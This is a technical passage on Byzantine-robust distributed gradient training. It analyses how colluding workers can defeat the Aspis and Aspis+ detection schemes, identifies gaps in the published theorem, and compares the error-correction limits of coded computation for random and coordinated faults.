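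Detection also lets the server recover the correct result for files that a vote would have gotten wrong. U1 and U2 could outvote U4 on the file {1,2,4}, but after detection the server ignores both of them and uses U4's copy. The server needs only one honest worker per file, and 34 of the 35 files have at least one.

The exception is {1,2,3}, which only the liars hold. Konstantinidis and colleagues count such files as corrupted. There are C(*q*, *r*) of them, so here the fraction is 1/35, or 0.029. But their algorithm never uses a false gradient for these files, because it includes a file in the average only if an accepted worker holds a copy. The server drops {1,2,3} and averages the other 34 gradients. By the definition used for DRACO and DETOX above, the corrupted fraction is 0 and the lost fraction is 0.029. If *r* is greater than *q*, the liars can't hold every copy of a file, so no files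 are lost.

With 15 workers, seven of them independently faulty, and only three copies of each file, Aspis recovers 420 of the 455 files and identifies the 35 to leave out. To recover every file by counting matching copies, a server would need nine copies of each.

This guarantee depends on Byzantine workers returning wrong results for every file they process, but a worker with a faulty chip may be right most of the time. Suppose U1 is the only faulty worker and gets one file wrong, {1,4,5}. It loses its edges to U4 and U5. The server still catches it, because the six honest workers form a clique of six, while the largest clique that includes U1 has five members.

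With two such workers, detection can fail by coincidence. Suppose U1 gets file {1,4,5} wrong, U2 gets file {2,4,5} wrong, and every other result is correct. Then U1, U2, U3, U6 and U7 all agree with one another, and so do U3, U4, U5, U6 and U7. The server finds two cliques of five and can't choose between them. The failure is harmless here because each faulty worker is outvoted two to one on the file it got wrong, but a coalition should aim to create such a tie deliberately.

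### A coalition that chooses whom to contradict

An honest worker may lose up to *q* edges, one to each liar, so the server has to tolerate *q* missing edges in any worker. The coalition can use this allowance. In the example, U1, U2 and U3 contradict only three honest workers, say U4, U5 and U6, and never contradict U7.

The liars need to know the assignment because what they send for each file depends on who else holds it. If two of them hold a file with U4, U5 or U6, they send the same false vector and win the vote. If the third holder is U7, they send the true gradient. A liar that is the only one holding a file also sends the true gradient, since it would lose the vote if it lied. On {1,2,3}, which has no honest holder, they all lie.

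The resulting graph has two cliques of four, {U1, U2, U3, U7} and {U4, U5, U6, U7}. This is the seven-worker example from the first section, and the server can't determine which clique is honest. The cliques are the same size because the three coalition members take the place of three honest workers. In general, the *q* coalition members form a clique with the *K* − 2*q* honest workers they never contradict. This clique has *q* + (*K* − 2*q*) = *K* − *q* members, as many as the honest clique.

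The server falls back on voting, and the coalition wins the vote on ten of the 35 files. The table shows the outcome for every file, with the independent Byzantine workers included for comparison.

| Holders of the file | Files | Independent liars | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liar | 4 | correct | correct |
| One liar, two honest workers | 18 | correct | correct |
| Two liars and U4, U5 or U6 | 9 | correct | corrupted |
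| Two liars and U7 | 3 | correct | correct |
| Three liars | 1 | lost | corrupted |

The corrupted fraction is 10/35, or 0.286, compared with 3/7, or 0.429, in a cluster without redundancy. To stay hidden, the liars leave the three files they share with U7 uncorrupted. They could win those votes too, but they would then contradict all four honest workers, so the server would expel them and they would corrupt nothing.

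To escape detection, the liars have to agree on which honest workers to contradict as well as on their false values. Suppose each liar contradicts a different set of three honest workers. U1 contradicts U4, U5 and U6, U2 contradicts U5, U6 and U7, and U3 contradicts U4, U6 and U7. Each liar still has three edges, the minimum for an honest worker, so the server can't identify it by counting edges. But no honest worker agrees with all three liars, and no clique containing a liar has more than three members. The four honest workers therefore form the only largest clique, and the server expels the liars.

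### Why the coalition can't win more

Konstantinidis and colleagues state as a theorem that the corrupted workers can corrupt at most C(2*q*, *r*)/2 files, whatever they do. The attack described above reaches this limit. For *q* = 3 and *r* = 3, C(6, 3) is 20, so the limit is 10. The limit doesn't depend on the number of workers *K*, because honest workers beyond the *q* that the coalition contradicts don't let it corrupt any more files.

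The proof counts the files on which liars can win the vote without being expelled. To avoid expulsion, a liar must keep at least *K* − *q* − 1 of its *K* − 1 possible edges, so it can contradict at most *q* other workers. Suppose *j* liars win the vote on a file by sending the same false vector. They need a majority, so *j* is at least (*r* + 1)/2. The other *r* − *j* holders sent something else, so they all belong to the set of workers that contradict every one of the *j* liars, which has at most *q* members.

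It remains to count the possibilities. There are C(*q*, *j*) ways to choose the *j* liars and at most C(*q*, *r* − *j*) ways to choose the other holders. The number of corrupted files is therefore at most the sum of

C(*q*, *j*) × C(*q*, *r* − *j*)

over every *j* from (*r* + 1)/2 to *r*. In the example, *j* = 2 contributes 3 × 3 = 9 files and *j* = 3 contributes 1.

The sum equals C(2*q*, *r*)/2. If *j* ran from 0 to *r*, it would count all C(2*q*, *r*) ways to draw *r* workers from two groups of *q*, the liars and the honest workers they contradict. Since *r* is odd, one group has the majority in every draw, and since the groups are the same size, the liars have it in exactly half of the draws. The liars reach this value when they all contradict the same *q* honest workers, because every combination the sum counts then corresponds to a real file.

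The limit is always below what the same workers could corrupt without redundancy. To see why, write C(2*q*, *r*)/C(*K*, *r*) as the product

(2*q*/*K*) × ((2*q* − 1)/(*K* − 1)) × …

with *r* factors. Half of the first factor is *q*/*K*, the fraction without redundancy. As long as corrupted workers are a minority, all the other factors are below 1 and make the fraction smaller. ByzShield with 15 workers gives no such assurance once six are corrupted.

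### How much collusion adds

The table gives the fractions for 15 workers and three copies. The Aspis columns are from Konstantinidis and colleagues. The column for voting alone assumes that the liars collude and that the server uses the Aspis assignment without trying to detect them. Its values come from counting trios as before.

| Corrupted workers | No redundancy | Voting alone | Aspis, independent liars | Aspis, coalition |
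|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.133 | 0.029 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.267 | 0.154 | 0.009 | 0.062 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.341 | 0.044 | 0.242 |
| 7 | 0.467 | 0.446 | 0.077 | 0.4 |

The 0.002 in the first row looks like a mistake. Two Byzantine workers can't make up all three holders of a file, so the formula C(*q*, *r*) gives 0. The printed value is 1/455, which is correct for three Byzantine workers. The independent column covers only files that the server drops, while the coalition column covers false gradients that win their votes.

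Detection helps most when few workers are corrupted. With four of the 15 corrupted, it cuts the coalition's share from 0.154 to 0.062, but with seven, it only cuts it from 0.446 to 0.4. A coalition of seven can contradict all but one of the eight honest workers without being detected, so it gives up very little by hiding.

The ratio between the last two columns falls as the number of corrupted workers grows. With four it is 28 files to 4, a factor of 7, and with seven it is 182 to 35, a factor of 5.2. In a large cluster it settles at a fixed value. Let *ε* = *q*/*K* be the corrupted share and keep it constant while *K* grows. For large *n*, C(*n*, *r*) is close to *n*^*r*/*r*!, so the two fractions approach

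independent: C(*q*, *r*)/C(*K*, *r*) → *ε*^*r*

coalition: C(2*q*, *r*)/(2C(*K*, *r*)) → (2*ε*)^*r*/2 = 2^(*r*−1) × *ε*^*r*.

Collusion therefore multiplies the fraction by 2^(*r*−1), or 4 with three copies. With a third of the workers corrupted, the published figures approach this as the cluster grows, from a factor of 6 with 15 workers to about 5 with 24.

With five copies the factor rises to 16, but both fractions are much smaller than with three, so the larger factor is not a reason to prefer three copies. If a fifth of the workers are corrupted, going from three copies to five reduces the coalition's fraction from 0.032 to about 0.005 and the independent fraction from 0.008 to 0.0003. The ratio grows because the independent fraction falls faster.

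Under the same approximation, with three copies of each file, a coalition wins about 3*ε*² − 2*ε*³ of the files with voting alone and 4*ε*³ with detection. Halving the corrupted share *ε* therefore cuts the fraction of files the coalition wins to an eighth with detection, compared with roughly a quarter without it. The two expressions are equal at *ε* = 1/2, where detection no longer helps.

### Checking the theorem

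The theorem covers "any adversarial strategy", but the proof deals only with rounds that end in a vote. It leaves out rounds in which the server finds a single largest clique and the clique contains liars. The cases and counts below come from working through the printed algorithm by hand, not from the Aspis papers.

Suppose the three liars in the example contradict only two honest workers, U4 and U5, instead of three. They now agree with U6 and U7, so {U1, U2, U3, U6, U7} is a clique of five, while the honest workers still form a clique of four. The largest clique is unique, so the server declares success and expels the honest workers U4 and U5.

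The liars can now return false gradients for every file whose holders are all among U1 to U5 and include at least one liar. This includes {1,4,5}, where U1 would have lost a vote, because the server has thrown out the two honest copies. The resulting ten false gradients are within the theorem's bound for *q* = 3, but the server includes them in a plain average because it treats all the remaining workers as honest.

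With more liars, the number of corrupted files itself exceeds the limit. If *q* liars contradict *q* − 1 honest workers, their clique has *K* − *q* + 1 members, one more than the honest clique. They then corrupt C(2*q* − 1, *r*) − C(*q* − 1, *r*) files, where the subtracted term counts files held only by the expelled honest workers. For *K* = 15, *q* = 4 and *r* = 3, this is 35 − 1 = 34 files, against the stated maximum of 28. Seven liars corrupt 266 files, against 182. This fraction, 0.585, is worse than with no redundancy, and the count is higher than the 203 files they would corrupt if the server only voted.

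Uncoordinated faults could, in principle, also trigger this error. If U1 got {1,4,5} wrong, U2 got {2,4,5} wrong and U3 got {3,4,5} wrong, the server would expel U4 and U5 and keep all three false gradients. Independent faults are unlikely to form this pattern by chance, but a coalition can produce it at will.

A second gap concerns what happens when detection fails. The proof assumes that a liar with too few edges can't take part, and the paper says the server can eliminate such workers at once. But the printed algorithm doesn't eliminate them before the vote, so all *r* holders of each file vote, including workers the server could already have identified as corrupted.

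A coalition can exploit this by having one member create a tie. With 15 workers and four liars again, one liar contradicts a single honest worker and agrees with the other ten, which produces two cliques of 11. The server declares detection unsuccessful, so the other three liars can lie on all their files. Together they win the 37 files that at least two of them hold. The tie-maker adds three more, each of which it shares with one of the other liars and the honest worker it contradicts. The coalition therefore wins 40 files, a fraction of 0.088 instead of 0.062.

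Later versions don't seem to close either gap. The 2022 conference paper, *Aspis* by Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, has the same detection rule and theorem. So does the 2024 journal article by Konstantinidis and colleagues, which also repeats both algorithms and the proof. Their attack experiments wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they used a coalition that contradicts exactly *q* honest workers.

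A stricter rule appears to fix it. The server first removes every worker with fewer than *K* − *q* − 1 edges, which never removes an honest one. It then lists the maximal cliques (those that no other worker could join) and accepts a clique if it is the only one with at least *K* − *q* members. Otherwise, it takes a vote among the remaining workers and drops any file without a strict majority.

Some maximal clique of at least *K* − *q* members always contains all the honest workers. If only one clique is that large, it must contain them all, so any liar in it has matched every honest worker on every file they share. Such a liar can have lied only on files with no honest holder, and there are at most C(*q*, *r*) of those. If there are several large cliques, the server votes. Removing a liar can help the remaining liars win a file, but only if most of the file's original holders were corrupted.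 The original counting argument then applies, with the removed liars included in the count, and the limit of C(2*q*, *r*)/2 holds.

Under this rule, the four liars that contradict three honest workers no longer get anyone expelled. Their clique has 12 members and the honest one has 11, both large enough to force a vote, and the liars win 22 files. But the rule requires the server to set a limit on *q*, which the printed clique search doesn't use, and a higher limit makes the server less likely to expel workers. If the server allows for three liars out of seven, a single faulty worker that gets one file wrong leaves cliques of six and five, both above the threshold of four. The server then takes a vote, which corrects the error but doesn't remove the faulty worker.

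The stricter rule still leaves one attack that comparing copies cannot catch. U1, U2 and U3 could return correct gradients for every file except {1,2,3}, for which they all send the same false vector. All copies of each file then match, so the graph has every possible edge and the server accepts all seven workers. The corrupted fraction is only 1/35, well within the theorem's limit, but the server takes a plain average of the 35 gradients, and one suitably chosen false gradient can move that average to any value. Setting *r* above *q* would rule this out, though with 15 workers even *r* = 5 requires 3,003 files and protects against only four Byzantine workers. A precaution that requires less computation would be to take the median in every round, even when detection appears to have succeeded.

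## Aspis over many rounds, and what corrupted gradients do to training

Aspis draws a new detection graph in every round, so it has to gather all its evidence within that round. This requires a file for every trio of workers, or 455 files for a cluster of 15. The batch size must then be a multiple of 455, and very large batches can slow training and produce models that do worse on new data. Konstantinidis and colleagues therefore designed a second scheme, Aspis+, for cases where the same workers stay corrupted over many rounds. The server can gather evidence over those rounds, so it needs far fewer files.

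Konstantinidis and colleagues consider an attack that lies between independent Byzantine workers and a fully coordinated coalition. A random set of *q* workers stays corrupted for a window of rounds (50 in the experiments), then a new random set replaces it. The corrupted workers return false gradients only on files where they hold a majority, and true gradients everywhere else. Konstantinidis and colleagues recommend Aspis+ for clusters with non-adversarial failures, but this attack is an odd model of such failures because a chip's faults don't depend on whether other faulty chips would give it a majority.

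### Seven files instead of 35

Aspis+ assigns files by a block design, a set of groups chosen so that every pair of workers appears together equally often. The best-known example is the Fano plane, which covers seven workers with seven groups of three:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,5}, {3,6,7}

Any two workers share exactly one file, and each worker computes three files instead of the 15 in Aspis. The experiments use designs with 35 files for 15 workers and 100 files for 25 workers, where Aspis would need 455 and 2,300.

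With so few files, a single round gives the server little evidence about colluders. Suppose U1 and U2 are corrupted. They hold a majority only on {1,2,3}, so they contradict only U3. If the assignment never changed, they could corrupt that file in every round and never lose more than one edge each. The server therefore shuffles the workers at random before each round. The groups keep the same structure, but U1 and U2 sometimes share their file with a different honest worker.

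### Three rounds to expose two colluders

The server also keeps its graph from one round to the next. It starts with an edge between every pair of workers and removes an edge as soon as the two workers disagree on any file. Removed edges stay removed until the detection window ends, after 15 rounds in the experiments, and the server then starts again with a complete graph. As in Aspis, an honest worker can lose at most *q* edges if the same *q* workers stay corrupted, so the server flags any worker with fewer than *K* − *q* − 1 edges, without searching for cliques.

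With seven workers and two liars, the threshold is four edges. Konstantinidis and colleagues give an example in which the shuffles produce these shared files:

| Round | File that U1 and U2 share | Honest worker they contradict | Edges left to each liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1,2,3} | U3 | 5 |
| 2 | {1,2,7} | U7 | 4 |
| 3 | {1,2,5} | U5 | 3 |

In the third round both liars fall below the threshold. The server ignores their votes for the rest of the window and uses U5's gradient for the file {1,2,5}. The liars have corrupted one of the seven files in each of the first two rounds and none after that. If each had lied on all its files, it would have contradicted every honest worker in the first round, because every pair of workers shares a file.

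Detection takes at least three rounds in this example. The third holder of the shared file is equally likely to be any of the five honest workers, so the chance that the liars meet three different ones in three rounds is 4/5 × 3/5, or 0.48. Detection takes 3.9 rounds on average, and the chance that the liars escape it for a whole 15-round window is about one in 100,000. With more liars, each one shares more files with the others, so it can contradict several honest workers in a round. Konstantinidis and colleagues report that Aspis+ found all the corrupted workers within five rounds in their training experiments, which had two or four corrupted workers out of 15, or seven or nine out of 25.

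The same memory helps against occasional faults. Suppose one of 15 workers has a faulty chip and the server allows for four corrupted workers. Each wrong gradient removes the faulty worker's edges to the two other workers that hold the same file. Three wrong gradients on files with different holders remove six edges, which is enough to flag the worker even if the errors are several rounds apart.

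### When the liars move or adapt

The server's reasoning holds only if the corrupted set stays fixed. Suppose U1 and U2 recover after the third round and U4 and U6 become corrupted in their place. U3 has already lost two edges. If U4 and U6 now share a file with U3 and return a different gradient for it, U3 is left with two edges and the server flags it, although U3 has never returned a corrupted gradient. U4 and U6 have lost only one edge each and remain unflagged.

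Konstantinidis and colleagues allow for some overlap of this kind, since their set of corrupted workers changes every 50 rounds and their graph restarts every 15. If the server flags more than *q* workers, it keeps only the *q* most recent flags. In this example that rule would still wrongly exclude U3, but only until the window ends. In *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training*, Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to another family of defences that rely on each worker's history.

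The five-round result also assumes that the liars ignore the shuffling. If U1 and U2 know who holds each file, they can decide in advance to contradict only U3 and U7, and answer honestly whenever they share their file with anyone else. Each then keeps four edges, and the server never flags them. They can lie in two rounds out of five on average, which gives a corrupted fraction of 2/5 × 1/7 = 2/35, or about 0.057.

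That equals the coalition bound for Aspis with two Byzantine workers out of seven. The two match because, over many shuffles, every trio of workers shares a file equally often. Against colluders that adapt in this way, Aspis+ spreads the damage over many rounds but does not change the average.

The server could make this harder by keeping the assignment secret. U1 and U2 can compare their files to find out that they share one, but not who the third holder is. They could instead lie in only two rounds of each 15-round window, and so lose at most two edges, whoever the third holder is. The corrupted fraction is then 2/(15 × 7), or 0.019. Konstantinidis and colleagues tested neither tactic.

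### Linear regression: a majority of false votes

The corrupted fraction matters because it affects the trained model. The simplest Aspis experiment fits a linear regression with 100 parameters to 50,000 artificial examples, using 15 workers. For each setting, the researchers ran 100 simulations of Aspis, of DETOX and of a cluster without redundancy. In all three, the server could fall back on a geometric median. Every round used all the examples, so differences in batch size can't explain the results.

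In one attack, the corrupted workers reversed their gradients. With two or four corrupted workers, Aspis, DETOX and a plain median without redundancy all reached a similar final error, although the plain median needed at least 100 rounds. With six, Aspis converged within 30 rounds, the plain median converged much more slowly, and DETOX diverged in all 100 runs. The corrupted fractions were 0.242 for Aspis, 0.4 for the plain median and 0.6 for DETOX, where the attacker won three of the five votes. No median is reliable when most of its inputs are false.

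Results were more mixed under other attacks. When the corrupted workers sent a constant vector, the plain median converged faster than Aspis, even though the median's corrupted fraction was larger. Under ALIE ("A Little Is Enough", the attack by Baruch and colleagues), every scheme converged in every run, including DETOX with most of its votes corrupted. The likely reason is that ALIE hides its false values within the spread of the honest ones. The artificial data contain no noise, so the honest gradients all shrink to zero as the model approaches the right answer, which leaves an ever narrower range for the false values.

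Konstantinidis and colleagues also prove convergence for problems of this type, by adapting a theorem of Chen, Su and Xu. They assume independent examples and a strongly convex error function, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The server takes the geometric median of the *f* file gradients, fewer than half of which are false. If there are *n* examples and *d* parameters, then with high probability the distance to the best model after *t* rounds is at most

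*ρ*^*t* × (starting distance) + *c*√(*df*/*n*),

where *ρ* is a number below 1 and *c* is a constant. The first term vanishes as training goes on. The second remains, and it grows with the number of files because each gradient then rests on fewer examples. Going from 15 files to 455 makes this term about 5.5 times larger.

The proof assumes the coalition bound, so the gaps in that bound are also gaps in the proof. It also requires each file to contain enough examples relative to the number of parameters. In the regression experiment, Aspis had about 110 examples per file for 100 parameters, which may be too few.

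### Image classification under ALIE

The larger experiments trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, as in the ByzShield tests. Every scheme went through the training data 16 times. With 15 workers, the attacker controlled two or four, and against both DETOX and Aspis it used the strategy that corrupts the most files.

Under ALIE, Aspis's final accuracy was on average at least 35 points higher than that of both the plain median and DETOX. With four corrupted workers, the corrupted fractions were 0.062 for Aspis, 0.267 for the plain median and 0.4 for DETOX. Aspis also did much better than Multi-Krum and Bulyan, a two-stage filter that first selects plausible gradients and then averages the values nearest the median. Bulyan needs at least 4*q* + 3 gradients, so with 15 workers it could not run against four corrupted ones. Results were similar with 21 workers.

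The advantage depends heavily on the attack. When the corrupted workers reversed their gradients, most schemes reached about 80% accuracy, except DETOX with four corrupted workers, which again failed. Aspis gained little from its much smaller corrupted fraction under this attack. Under Fall of Empires, an attack that tries to make the combined update point away from the true gradient, Aspis led by a margin that grew with the number of corrupted workers. Against independent Byzantine workers, Aspis improved accuracy mainly under ALIE. Konstantinidis and colleagues report an average advantage of 25 points under the most sophisticated attacks, across strong and weak scenarios.

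Aspis+ was tested only against randomly chosen workers that sent false gradients wherever they had a majority. With 15 workers and the ALIE attack, it beat the other methods by at least 15 points. With 25 workers, seven of which were corrupted and sent a constant vector, it led by at least 20 points, and by more when nine were corrupted. In this second test, the other methods combined gradients with signSGD, which keeps only the sign of each entry and takes a majority vote, while Aspis+ used a median, so part of the gap could come from the aggregation rule.

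### Different batches for different methods

The comparison under ALIE has a more serious weakness, which is that the methods used very different batch sizes. With 15 workers, DETOX and the methods without redundancy used batches of 480 images, following the advice of Rajput and colleagues. Aspis used batches of 14,560, or 32 images for each of its 455 files. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 16 passes through them give Aspis about 55 updates and the other methods about 1,670.

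This difference could push the result in either direction. Fewer updates usually hurt a model that goes through the data a fixed number of times, but a large batch makes ALIE easier to resist. If the plain median had used batches of 14,560, each worker would have averaged about 970 images instead of 32, and the honest gradients would have been roughly 5.5 times closer together. ALIE could not then have shifted its gradients as far without standing out. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method, but they report no run of the plain median with the large batch, so it is unclear how much of the 35 points comes from detecting and outvoting Byzantine workers.

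Batch size probably also explains the weak results under reversed gradients. Aspis used 1,365 images per batch there, about three times as many as its competitors, so it made about a third as many updates. Konstantinidis and colleagues themselves blame the large batches.

The Aspis+ test under ALIE is a fairer comparison, because its batches of 770 images are much closer to 480. Aspis+ led by at least 15 points in that test, which is better evidence that a smaller corrupted fraction improves accuracy, although the attackers did not try to avoid detection.

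The researchers repeated the main ALIE tests with a second random seed. Aspis reached nearly the same accuracy both times, while the other methods varied more. The researchers say most earlier papers used only one seed, but two are still too few to estimate the size of the variation.

### What it costs to run

Aspis took up to five times as long as other schemes to complete the same number of passes through the data. This figure is a poor guide to the delay on a real network, because Konstantinidis and colleagues did not aim to measure time in detail and, after some early runs on a real cluster, simulated the server and all the workers on a single machine.

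The network traffic alone would be considerable with Aspis. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so each gradient takes up about 45 megabytes. With 15 workers and three copies of each of the 455 files, the server receives 1,365 gradients per round, or about 61 gigabytes. For a model with a billion parameters, the total would be about 5.5 terabytes. Aspis+ needs only 105 gradients per round for the same cluster. Konstantinidis and colleagues recommend Aspis for large datasets and fairly compact models, and they name memory as the main obstacle to using it on larger models.

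### No larger test so far

These experiments date from 2021 to 2023, and the largest training run used 25 workers. No one appears to have independently replicated Aspis or Aspis+, or to have run a larger test of either in 2025 or 2026.

Most recent work on redundancy has taken other approaches. Li and colleagues also reshuffle overlapping tasks in every round, but each worker sends only the average of its gradients, and the server combines these averages with a robust rule without trying to identify Byzantine workers. They compared their method with DRACO, not with Aspis, and nearly matched DRACO's result with about half the computation (20 gradients per worker instead of 41).

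Other methods let the server compute a few results itself. *Interactive Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding for General Data Assignments* (2024) recovers the exact gradient with only *q* + 1 copies of each file, but requires extra communication and a small number of these server computations. *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations* (Rajesh, Karamchandani and Prabhakaran, 2025) works out how many are necessary. With *q* + *u* copies of each file, where *u* is at least 1, every file has at least *u* honest holders, so any answer given by fewer than *u* workers must be false. If several answers remain, each has at least *u* workers behind it, and recomputing the file exposes at least *u* corrupted workers. The server therefore never needs more than *q*/*u* recomputations, rounded down. With five corrupted workers and seven copies, it needs at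 most two. This approach would settle the kind of tie that defeats Aspis, but it needs more than *q* copies of each file, and Aspis often runs with fewer.

Small image tasks remain common in this field. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) tests its methods on CIFAR-10 with 17 workers and includes ALIE among the attacks. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) also uses CIFAR-10, with 20 workers, eight of them Byzantine. Both train ResNet-20, another small network.

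*SENTINEL* (2026) trained Llama-3 language models on web text and reports F1 scores above 81% for detecting attacks (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attackers caught). But it studies pipeline training, in which each worker handles one stage of the model, and it flags workers whose values drift too far from the usual range. Aspis instead compares exact copies, so these results are not evidence of how well it would work on a model of that size.

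## Coded computation: random errors and coordinated errors

Voting and Aspis need several workers to do the same task so that the server can compare their answers. Coded computation gives every worker a different task, designed so that the correct answers satisfy a known mathematical relation. If a few answers break the relation, the server can work out which ones are wrong. It can correct almost twice as many errors when they are random as when the corrupted workers coordinate them.

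### Six points on a line

Suppose the server wants to multiply two blocks of data, A and B, by the same vector *v*. It numbers six workers 1 to 6 and sends worker *x* the mixture A + *x*B, which is the same size as a single block. The worker multiplies the mixture by *v* and returns A*v* + *x*B*v*. Each worker does half as much computation as the whole job requires, so the six workers together do three times as much as a single honest machine would.

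If the true value of one entry is 10 in A*v* and 2 in B*v*, the correct answers for that entry are 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 and 22, which lie on the line 10 + 2*x*. Any two correct answers determine this line, which gives the server this entry of both products.

Suppose workers 4, 5 and 6 are faulty and independently return 7, 31 and −4. The three honest workers' points still lie on the true line, and no other line passes through more than two of the six points. The server picks the line that passes through the most points and gets the right answer, even though half of the workers are wrong.

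Three colluders can do better by returning 13, 10 and 7. These points lie on the line 25 − 3*x*, which also passes through worker 3's honest answer of 16. The false line therefore fits four answers, and the true line fits only three. As with the two equal cliques in Aspis, one honest worker agrees with both sides. The server accepts 25 and −3 as the two products and flags honest workers 1 and 2 as Byzantine.

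The colluders only have to agree on an error of −5(*x* − 3), which is zero for worker 3, and add it to their own correct answers of 18, 20 and 22. They don't need to know what the honest workers return. The sum of two lines is a line, so the attack works whatever the data are.

### The two limits

If the server splits the job into *k* blocks, the line becomes a polynomial with *k* coefficients. Each worker returns one value of the polynomial, and any *k* correct values determine it. The number *k* is called the recovery threshold, and codes of this type are called Reed-Solomon codes. Each of the *K* workers does 1/*k* of the job, so the total computation is *K/k* times that of one machine.

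Two different polynomials with *k* coefficients agree at no more than *k* − 1 points. A coalition of *q* workers can therefore make a false polynomial match at most *q* + *k* − 1 reports, while the true one matches the *K* − *q* honest reports. The true polynomial is certain to win if *K* − *q* is greater than *q* + *k* − 1, which means

*q* ≤ (*K* − *k*)/2, rounded down.

If the errors are random, a false polynomial can still pass through any *k* of the reports, but it would match another one only by coincidence. The server then needs just *k* + 1 honest workers, so the limit is

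*q* ≤ *K* − *k* − 1.

Subramaniam, Heiderzadeh and Narayanan (2019) compare the two limits in *Collaborative Decoding of Polynomial Codes for Distributed Computation*. The lower limit covers every possible pattern of errors. The higher one, which they credit to Dutta and colleagues, holds with probability 1 if the errors are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution.

If *k* = 1, every worker does the whole job, and the limits reduce to those for plain copies, which are 2*q* + 1 copies against a coalition and *q* + 2 against independent faults.

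With 12 workers and a threshold of 4, the server can correct any four errors, or up to seven if they are random. The table shows how many reports match the true curve and how many can match a false one.

| Corrupted workers | True curve | Best false curve, random errors | Best false curve, coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 11 |

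Voting in four groups of three would take the same amount of computation, but two colluders in one group could corrupt a file, whereas the code withstands any four colluders. With five, the corrupted fraction can jump from 0 to 1, because they can choose an error curve that is zero for three honest workers and changes the results for all four blocks. Under group voting, the same five workers could win at most two of the four votes. The server also gets no warning that the code has failed, because only four reports lie off the winning curve, which is within the number the server is designed to tolerate, and all four come from honest workers.

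Codes also restrict what the workers can compute. Lagrange coded computing, a related scheme, handles any polynomial function of the data, but for a function of degree *d*, the threshold for *b* blocks rises to (*b* − 1)*d* + 1. For four blocks and a quadratic function, such as multiplying a matrix by its own transpose, the threshold is 7. Twelve workers can then withstand only two coordinated errors or four random ones. The gradient of a deep network is usually not a polynomial in the data, so a code can protect the matrix multiplications inside the calculation but not the whole gradient at once.

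### What "random" requires

The proof assumes Gaussian errors, but it only requires that the errors vary continuously and satisfy no exact relation that would put them on a common curve. Workers can collude on when to lie without violating this condition, as long as they choose the false values independently.

If the server records missing replies as zeros, they match one another, just as they do in a vote. With seven of the 12 workers down, the curve that is zero everywhere fits seven points and the true curve fits only five, so the server chooses the zero curve. If the server leaves the missing replies out, it needs only four correct answers and can lose eight workers. The code needs one extra worker for each missing reply it tolerates and two for each coordinated error.

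### Finding seven faulty workers at once

Up to the higher limit, the right answer can be distinguished from wrong ones, but the limit doesn't provide a fast way to find it. With 12 workers and seven errors, the server could try all 792 ways to choose the faulty workers, but with 60 workers and 20 errors there are about 4 × 10^15.

Subramaniam and colleagues avoid this search by using the many numbers that each worker returns. Each entry of the result has its own curve, but the same workers are faulty in every entry. The server can therefore pool the evidence from all the entries, a method called collaborative decoding.

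For each entry, the server computes *K* − *k* weighted sums of the reports, with weights chosen so that every sum is zero if all the reports are correct. The sums therefore depend only on the errors, as in the version of DRACO that arranges files in a circle. The server then solves for a polynomial whose roots identify the faulty workers. With *q* faulty workers, this polynomial has *q* unknown coefficients, and the sums for each entry provide *K* − *k* − *q* linear equations for them. Once the server has found the roots, it can calculate the errors and subtract them.

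With *L* entries, the server has *L*(*K* − *k* − *q*) equations for the same *q* unknowns. It needs at least as many equations as unknowns, so

*q* ≤ (*L*/(*L* + 1)) × (*K* − *k*).

With 12 workers and a threshold of 4, the server can find four faulty workers from one gradient entry, five from two entries, and six from three. Seven faulty workers leave only one equation per entry, so the server needs seven entries, which is not a problem when a gradient has millions.

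The server doesn't need to know *q* in advance, because an existing algorithm finds the shortest polynomial that fits all the sums. The computation required grows as *Lq*² + *K*, whereas for an exhaustive search it can grow exponentially with the number of workers.

Rounding errors make the method slightly less reliable in practice. In simulations with 20 workers, a threshold of 12 and seven random errors, decoding failed in 0.26% of trials with seven entries and 0.08% with eight. It never failed in 12,500 trials with 20 entries.

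Pooling also requires the errors to affect enough entries. If seven faulty workers got the same single entry wrong, the other entries would add no information, and the fast method would find at most four of the seven. Pooling does not stop a coalition either, because the coalition can spare the same three honest workers in every entry.

### Attackers who don't collude

A smaller check is enough to detect many independent errors. Any *k* + 1 correct reports satisfy one linear equation. On a line, for example, three neighbouring points satisfy *y*₄ − 2*y*₅ + *y*₆ = 0. The independent answers 7, 31 and −4 give −59, so at least one is wrong. The colluders' answers 13, 10 and 7 give 0 and pass the check, because their errors cancel.

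In *Identifying Reliable Machines for Distributed Matrix-Vector Multiplication*, Jain, Cardone and Mohajer describe an earlier scheme that uses such checks. If the attackers don't collude, the scheme recovers the correct result with very high probability whenever *K* − *k* is greater than *q*, the same limit as for random errors. The paper then studies attackers that corrupt each result with some probability *α*, and proposes four ways for the server to find a set of unattacked workers.

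A corrupted worker that errs only occasionally takes longer to detect, because it may answer correctly when tested. *Probabilistic Group Testing in Distributed Computing with Attacked Workers* (Jain, Cardone and Mohajer, 2023) gives a method that tests workers in groups and finds the corrupted ones in a number of tests proportional to *q* log(*K*)/*α*. A worker that errs half as often therefore takes about twice as many tests to find.

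### Hiding behind rounding errors

Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results, so even honest reports lie only close to the true curve, and a coalition can exploit this. *Robust Analog Lagrange Coded Computing* analyses a code for rounded numbers in which the server first locates the corrupted workers and then removes their errors. Rounding makes the errors harder to locate, and if the server locates them wrongly, it changes honest results and leaves false ones in place. Here too, the server does better by combining evidence from many entries.

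The researchers then designed attacks to make the server mislocate errors as often as possible. They proved that the coalition does the most damage when some of its members add no error.

### Keeping several answers and checking them

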